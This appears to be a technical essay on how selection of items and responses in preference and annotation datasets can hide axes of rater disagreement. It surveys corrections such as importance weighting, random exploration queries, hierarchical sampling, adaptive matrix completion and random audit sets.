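Community Alignment addresses a problem that arises before anyone selects an item. If a user tells a chatbot about a bereavement and all the candidate responses are secular, choices between them can't show that some people would have preferred a religious one. Candidates are usually drawn independently from one or more language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested this method with 21 models and 60 everyday prompts. It classified responses along two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical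 security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four responses included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If every response had the same independent chance of expressing traditional values, that chance would be about 4%, and a set would need 23 responses to have a 60% chance of including one. The researchers raised the shares to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, still with sets of four, by asking a model to write all four responses at once and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

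They also tested whether the difference affects what a model can learn. A GPT-4o judge with a known preference for one of the four values chose between responses to PRISM's prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on its choices. The same judge then compared each tuned model's responses with the original model's to decide which suited that value better. Models tuned on choices between PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 models, won only slightly more often than chance, while those tuned on choices between the more varied responses won about 70% to 90% of the time.

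This is good evidence of starvation without any adaptive selection, since the preference was present in every label but the items failed to bring it out. But it tests only two dimensions, which the researchers already had in mind. The instruction to represent "diverse values" doesn't specify which values to include, so a contrast that the language model seldom produces could still be missing, and 40% of the response sets did leave out traditional values.

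The full dataset has 233,319 comparisons. Annotators chose among four responses, both to prompts the project supplied and to prompts they wrote. In the first turn of each conversation, three responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was a model's default. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which provides some of the overlap between raters that PRISM lacks.

A separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries found that their choices among hand-picked responses were spread widely over both dimensions. Part of that spread must be chance, which reduces the apparent conflict with the null result. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these dimensions. If those were divided evenly, a person's score on each dimension is the average of about seven choices, each coded 0, 0.5 or 1. Even if people did not differ, seven random choices each would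 give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The survey also offered opposite poles of one value dimension, while the annotators in Community Alignment chose among responses that could differ in many other ways.

PluriHarms varies the prompts instead of the responses. Li and colleagues began with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, graded from benign to clearly harmful. Other models tagged every version with the harmful actions, effects and human values involved. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies sets of prompts and keeps the better sets, then searched for 150 prompts that matched the intended mix, with at most two versions of the same original prompt.

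Li and colleagues used the harm grade as a rough guide to disagreement, and checked it only after collecting the ratings. The grades correlated with the human ratings at 0.59. Choosing prompts by grade can still hide some disagreements. The two most benign grades make up 18% of the pool but only 3% of the intended benchmark, which is four or five prompts instead of the 27 that proportional sampling would give. If some people object to requests that the language model grades as harmless, perhaps for religious reasons, few prompts would reveal it. The even coverage of actions, effects and values reduces this risk for subjects on the list of tags.

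On PluriHarms, GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when given 100 of their other ratings than when given average ratings. Its average error was 0.196 rather than 0.254 on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not contradict the null result for preference data, because ratings also reflect how people use the scale. Someone who rates every prompt higher than average by the same amount is easier to predict from their own ratings. This difference in leniency does not require a preference axis, and it disappears when people choose between two responses.

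### Agreement in a corpus built for divergence

Projects often report how well their raters agree, and a common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports values of 0.111 and 0.066 for two groups of people who judged the harmfulness of social media posts. In most annotation projects, values this low would suggest careless raters or unclear instructions.

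But the researchers had written the 30 posts to divide people. Each had to look like an ordinary opinion to some readers and mean something different to people with direct experience of the group it was about. They excluded posts that almost everyone would find toxic. They therefore describe near-chance agreement as "a property of the sampling frame" rather than a fault in the annotators, and compare alpha only between groups that judged the same posts.

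The way items are selected can lower alpha even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose raters answer yes or no, half of all answers are yes, and raters are unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest. With many raters, alpha is 1 minus the share of split items. If 10% of the pool consists of split items, a random sample gives an alpha of about 0.9. If a selection rule raises their share of the sample to 90%, alpha falls to 0.1.

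Alpha, like the spread of answers on single items, does not measure the number of axes on which raters differ. On the split items, alpha is zero whether the same half of the raters say yes every time or each rater flips a coin. Low agreement in selected data is therefore no evidence that a project has found many kinds of difference among raters. Adaptive essay comparisons can lead to the opposite error, because selection inflates reliability and makes a result look more trustworthy than it is.

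Differences between raters can also stay hidden when raters don't discuss their own experience before labelling. Munir and colleagues recruited 104 people. Before labelling, 60 of them read about a contested public situation and talked briefly with a chatbot about their own experience, which the program turned into a short first-person account. The other 44 went straight to the posts. Labels varied more in the first group, with an average entropy of 2.05 bits per post compared with 1.88 in the second.

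On posts about gender, the average harm rating hardly changed, but the entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits because people moved in opposite directions. That result comes from fewer than a dozen posts, and the researchers regard their effects as an upper bound because they chose divisive material. Still, it suggests that rater weights are not entirely fixed. A project could send raters the right items and still miss an axis of disagreement if the task gave them no reason to draw on the experience that divides them.

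## Corrections and what they can recover

A team that suspects a feedback loop can correct its existing labels or change how it selects the next items to annotate. The correction that takes the least work is to reweight the existing labels.

### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

Importance weighting counts a label more heavily if the program was unlikely to ask for it. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, apply it to items that arrive one at a time:

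1. The program uses the labels so far to set a query probability for the new item.
2. It asks for the label with that probability and otherwise skips the item.
3. It gives each new label a weight of 1 divided by the query probability.
4. It refits the model to the weighted labels.

An item with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times when it is labeled, to make up for the nine similar items that the program skips on average. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if the query probability never falls below a fixed floor, the program converges on the best model in a finite class, whatever the data. In the four-group example, the program would occasionally request a label for a point in group 2, give it a large weight, and eventually move the threshold to the right place.

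The proof allows for up to 2/floor² times as many labels as ordinary training, which is 200 times as many for a floor of 0.1. But in a test on handwritten 3s and 5s with that floor, the method matched training on all the labels while using only 65.6% of them. Another version has no floor and sets an item's probability of being labeled by how much the surviving models differ on it. It used less than a third of the labels. This version is safe when the goal is to find the best model in the class, but if every surviving one-axis model makes the same prediction for an item, the item never gets a label, even if it would reveal a second axis.

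Simple weights are biased when the program picks from a fixed pool, because it cannot pick the same item twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias:

weight of label m = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, and q is the probability that the program would pick this item for query m. If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, all the weights are 1.

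Suppose the project in the worked example chose each item at random with a probability of 20% and otherwise used the plug-in rule, breaking ties at random. The first query would have a weight of 4.6 if it went to a B item and 0.59 if it went to an A item. After 100 queries, the project would have labeled about 89 A items and 11 B items, and the two groups would have roughly equal total weights, as they should. But because the weights are unequal across items, estimates from these 100 labels would be only about as precise as estimates from 37 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula.

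Weighting cannot correct for items that have no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that the corrected estimate treats the model's error on those items as zero. In the worked example, the fitted model's average squared error over the pool was 0.32. If no B item could be selected, the corrected estimate would be 0.002, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected estimate of 0.004 from the A items.

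Correct weights do not always improve the model. Farquhar and colleagues found that they helped linear regression but were ineffective or harmful for neural networks. They argue that selected items tend to be hard, which makes the model's error look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low, so correcting only the first bias exposes the second. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this on networks that overfit less, using nine regression datasets and 40 runs on each. The weights removed the bias from the error estimates, but training with them did not improve predictions. Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights added variance, which cancelled the gain from removing the bias.

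A model with only a few axes probably behaves more like linear regression here, because it cannot fit every contrast and the weights affect which ones it fits. In the earlier pool of 30% A items and 70% B items, correct weights would lead a one-axis model to learn B instead of A. Its error would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, but it would still have only one axis.

### Reserving queries for random items

The random queries that make weighting possible also reduce starvation on their own. The next table extends the worked example to different shares of random queries, without weighting. Its last column is the effective dimension of the model's predictions for the whole pool, where the true value is 2.

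| Random share of 100 queries | A items labelled | B items labelled | Effective dimension, labelled set | Effective dimension, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 118 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 113 | 7 | 1.12 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 107 | 13 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 50% | 92 | 28 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 100% | 68 | 52 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

*Numbers of items are averages, rounded.*

Choosing 20% of queries at random recovers most of the missing dimension in the predictions and lowers A's estimated loading only from 0.94 to 0.93. The labelled set still looks nearly one-dimensional, so an analyst who measured it instead of the predictions would miss most of the improvement. The example favours this correction because B items make up half the pool and the model already has an axis for them. If B items were 2% of the pool, 20 random queries would include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

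Dasgupta and Freund (2023), in *Active learning using region-based sampling*, make one random background query for every focused one. They do this because labels can change within an arbitrarily small region, so one can never be sure that an area needs no more queries. Polis's boost for new statements is a more limited form of exploration, since it fades as votes come in.

Recent tests of rules that mix random and model-based selection do not agree on the best share of random choices. *EV9V* (2026) tests a classifier for heart-ultrasound videos, using a rule that picks either the segment with the highest estimated certainty or a random one. It reports the best validation accuracy with 80% random choices and the best test accuracy with 40%. On validation data, 10% was the worst of the shares tried. The two best shares are so far apart that which one came out ahead may be mostly noise.

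*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares five rules for choosing questions on four datasets. A softened rule, which draws questions at random but gives uncertain ones a higher probability, did best in validation on two datasets. Rules that always took the top-scoring question did best on the other two, and purely random choice did best on none.

Selecting items by model uncertainty instead of predicted disagreement may not help either. In *probly* (2026), the strongest active learners used methods that capture only the randomness in labels, and the role of model uncertainty was less clear than the usual arguments for it suggest. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) reports that combining model uncertainty with label noise consistently works better than using model uncertainty alone. All four tests measure prediction,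 and none covers the axes along which raters disagree.

Other methods use results to decide when to explore. *FunnelAL* (2026) describes a program that looks for examples of one class. It takes the most promising items until the average share of hits in the last three batches falls below 70%, then changes its rule. A similar trigger would not stop the loop in the worked example, because every A item actually divides raters, so the program would keep succeeding until it ran out of A items.

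*Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) describes a method that chooses among several selection rules by how much each has improved the model on a validation set. If the validation items come from the selected labels, rules that improve the known axes will look best. A random validation set would avoid this, but the project could no longer use that set as an independent audit.

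### Drawing at random within clusters

Random queries are inefficient when a contrast is rare but confined to one kind of item. Dasgupta and Hsu's hierarchical sampling first sorts the unlabelled items into a tree of clusters by similarity. It requests labels for random items from a large cluster and splits the cluster if the labels show that its branches differ. It then favours large clusters with mixed labels, but still sometimes queries clusters that look uniform.

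Hierarchical sampling can keep rare classes from being missed, using relatively few queries. On 43,500 examples in seven classes, the smallest of which had about six members, it found every class in 880 queries, whereas random sampling needed more than 8,000. It was less efficient for refining a classifier. On handwritten digits, querying near the current decision boundary overtook it after about 2,000 labels.

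The method depends on clusters that match the judgements. Dasgupta and Hsu found that clusters of newsgroup posts based on raw word counts matched the labels poorly, so they had to try other representations of the text. Suppose 2% of a pool shows the missing axis, and a project draws three items from each of 50 equal clusters. If the items that show the axis fill one cluster, the project is certain to label three of them. If they are spread evenly over all the clusters, 150 draws give about a 95% chance of finding at least one, no better than ordinary random sampling. A contrast between caution and permissiveness, for example, might run through every topic, so clusters based on topic would not help to find it.

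Disputed items can also draw too many queries. Dasgupta and Hsu consider two clusters of equal size, one with 5% minority labels and one with 50%. Their program sends ten times as many queries to the evenly split cluster, even if dividing it further couldn't make it more uniform. They prove that the damage to classification is limited, but a project with subjective labels could have many such clusters.

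Dasgupta and Freund call hierarchical sampling poorly suited to noisy data. To recognise the problem, they use overlapping neighbourhoods and query a point when one neighbourhood around it is mostly plus and another is mostly minus. If the labels are evenly mixed throughout, they see little to gain from more queries. That makes sense when every item has one best label. In rater data, however, the same people may be saying yes throughout an evenly mixed region, which would be the pattern the project wants to find. Detecting this pattern requires a test that tracks who gave each rating.

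### Testing whether the current axes explain an item

Adaptive matrix completion includes such a test. Krishnamurthy and Singh (2013), in *Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Completion via Adaptive Sampling*, fill in a table by looking for columns that the current basis cannot explain. With raters as rows and items as columns, the procedure is:

1. Start with an empty basis and choose a few raters at random.
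2. Collect their ratings of the next item.
3. Check whether some combination of the basis directions reproduces those ratings exactly.
4. If one does, use it to fill in everyone else's ratings of the item.
5. If none does, ask all the raters about the item, add the new direction to the basis, and choose a new random group of raters.

The procedure breaks the loop at the starvation stage by giving every item some ratings, whatever the model predicts for it. It also works against apparent compactness by adding a direction when the existing ones don't fit the ratings. The ratings by Ana, Ben and Cara show how searching for misfit differs from searching for predicted disagreement. The model has a baseline and one axis, on which their weights are +1, 0 and −1.

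| | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by Ana, Ben and Cara | 2, 4, 6 | 5, 2, 5 |
| Best fit with a baseline and one axis | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Disagreement in the fitted model (variance) | 2.67 | 0 |
| Misfit (sum of squared errors) | 0 | 6 |

A plug-in rule would favour items like item 4, which the model already explains, while a misfit test would single out item 5. The test needs ratings from all three people, though, because if only Ana and Cara had rated item 5, a baseline of 5 and a loading of 0 would fit their ratings perfectly. The number of raters must exceed the number of quantities the model fits to the item.

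With d raters, n items, r directions and m raters per test, the method needs about dr + nm ratings. For 200 raters, 1,000 items, three directions and 20 raters per test, that is 20,600 ratings, compared with 200,000 if every rater rated every item. The guarantee in *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation* (Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2018) requires far more. Even in the most favourable case, a 95% chance of success with three directions would require about 5,400 ratings per item, and the panel has only 200 raters. The paper's simulations needed much less data. In the 2013 version, they rebuilt a 1,000 by 1,000 table with ten directions from about 7% of its cells.

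Krishnamurthy and Singh also prove that if the variation may be concentrated in a few columns, any sampling plan fixed in advance, including random sampling, needs a number of ratings proportional to the size of the whole table. An adaptive program can find such a column with a few ratings and then look at it closely. Adaptive selection can therefore help discover axes, provided it responds to misfit.

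### Noise and sparse raters

The exact test fails with real ratings because noise makes nearly every item misfit. The program would add a direction for each one until the basis had as many directions as the test had raters. After that, any set of ratings would fit.

A project can instead set a threshold that noise alone exceeds only 5% of the time. Suppose the model fits a baseline and one known axis, the noise has a variance of 1, and a missing axis adds a variance of 1 to some items. With this threshold, the project would detect such an item 22% of the time with four raters, 46% with ten and 92% with 40.

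If 20 items in a pool of 1,000 show the missing axis, a test with ten raters would flag about nine of them, along with 49 ordinary items. The project could then ask 30 more people about each of the 58 flagged items. The two rounds would take about 11,740 ratings, compared with 40,000 for asking 40 people about every item. The second round would also help distinguish a real axis from confusing wording. Both can cause misfit, but confusing wording is less likely to divide the same people on other items.

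Krishnamurthy and Singh's version for noisy tables works in rounds. It selects columns to observe in full with probability proportional to their estimated squared misfit, so it needs no sharp threshold. The analysis assumes that noise has the same variance everywhere. If some items are simply harder to judge, the method will collect extra ratings for them.

Another method for noisy tables in the 2018 paper is closer to selection by disagreement. It samples random entries from every column to estimate how much the column varies, then collects more entries from the columns that vary most. It rescales the entries so that extra sampling does not make a column look more important. If a project subtracted each item's average rating beforehand, the method would send more raters to the most divisive items. But it would measure disagreement on every item instead of predicting it from a model that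 may lack an axis.

Both approaches work poorly for views that few people hold. Krishnamurthy and Singh give the extreme case of a table with one non-zero cell, where a program must look at the whole table to be sure of finding that cell. Even if five people on a panel of 200 differ from everyone else, a random group of ten will include none of them 77% of the time.

The test also needs raters whose weights are already known, and full sampling needs a panel that stays available. Many annotation projects have neither. In a large pool, even a small test on every item requires too many ratings. Ten ratings for each prompt that Li and colleagues generated would be over 40 times as many as they collected. A project with a pool that large can run the test on a random sample of it.

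### The size of an audit set

A random audit set is such a sample, with the added condition that the project keeps it out of selection and fitting. The chance that n random items include at least one that shows a given axis is

1 − (1 − share of items that show the axis)^n

If 2% of items are of a given type, a random sample needs 149 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one of that type, and about 458 to have the same chance of including at least five.

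| Share of items that show the axis | Items for a 95% chance of at least one | Items for a 95% chance of at least five | Ratings for at least five, with 40 people per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 183 | 7,320 |
| 2% | 149 | About 458 | 18,320 |
| 1% | 299 | About 915 | 36,600 |

A much smaller audit is enough for a common axis. In the worked example, where B items make up half of the pool, a random sample of ten items would contain no B items only about once in 1,000 tries.

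One item can show that the model is incomplete, but identifying an axis takes several, because a single misfit may come from ambiguous wording. Using more items also places people on the axis more accurately. If the axis and the noise contribute equal variance, the unexplained part of a person's rating on one item has a correlation of 0.71 with their true weight on the axis. Averaging over five items, aligned in the same direction, raises the correlation to 0.91.

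Each item also needs enough raters. In an audit of 458 items, about nine would show an axis with a 2% share. Suppose the same ten people rated every item, and the analyst removed the baselines and known axes. Under the approximation from the earlier elbow example, the new axis would have an eigenvalue of about 609, and noise alone could produce one of about 603, which is too close to tell apart reliably. With 40 people, the values would be about 909 and 769.

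Rating all 458 audit items is a lot to ask of one person, since Li and colleagues' participants rated 150 each. If 122 people each rated a random 150 of the items, every item would still have about 40 ratings, but any two items would have only about 13 raters in common, which would make a shared pattern harder to see. A smaller panel that returns for several sessions may work better.

### What to report from the audit set

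To measure how much of the variance between raters the model leaves unexplained, the project should keep the learned axes and rater weights fixed, fit each audit item's baseline and loadings to half of its raters, and predict the other half's ratings. The unexplained share is the squared error of those predictions divided by the total variance between raters. In the worked example, with only axis A in the model and no noise, this share would be about 2% on the labelled set and 50% on a large audit set.

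Real ratings also contain noise, which the project can estimate by asking some people to rate the same items again. Any misfit that remains after subtracting this noise may come from a missing axis. An axis that appears in 2% of items may add only about 2% to the total misfit, so the project should also report which items fit worst and whether the same people account for their misfit.

**Number of axes.** The analyst can fit models with increasing numbers of axes to the audit ratings alone and compare how well they predict ratings left out of the fit. The report should give the number that predicts best, and the effective dimension, beside the same figures for the selected labels. Chun and colleagues' correction for small samples is easier to justify here because the audit items are a random sample, but it also requires a random sample of raters. The number of axes is best read as a minimum,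 because an audit of 149 items would contain only about three that show an axis with a 2% share, which may be too few to detect it.

The project repeats the labelling cycle from several random seed sets and compares the resulting models' predictions of how raters will differ on the audit items. In the worked example, each run would settle on taxes or farm animals with equal probability. Two runs would agree by chance half the time, but five would all agree only about 6% of the time. Five short runs of 20 queries use as many queries as one run of 100, though each needs its own seed set.

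Agreement between runs is useful only when considered alongside the unexplained variance. If the runs agree and the audit finds little unexplained variance beyond noise, a large missing axis of disagreement is unlikely. If the runs agree but much of the variance remains unexplained, the selection rule or the model is probably missing the same thing in every run.

If the audit leads the project to add an axis, the audited items have helped shape the model and can no longer provide an independent check on it. The project can prepare for this by drawing two audit sets at the start and leaving the second unlabelled until it has revised the model.
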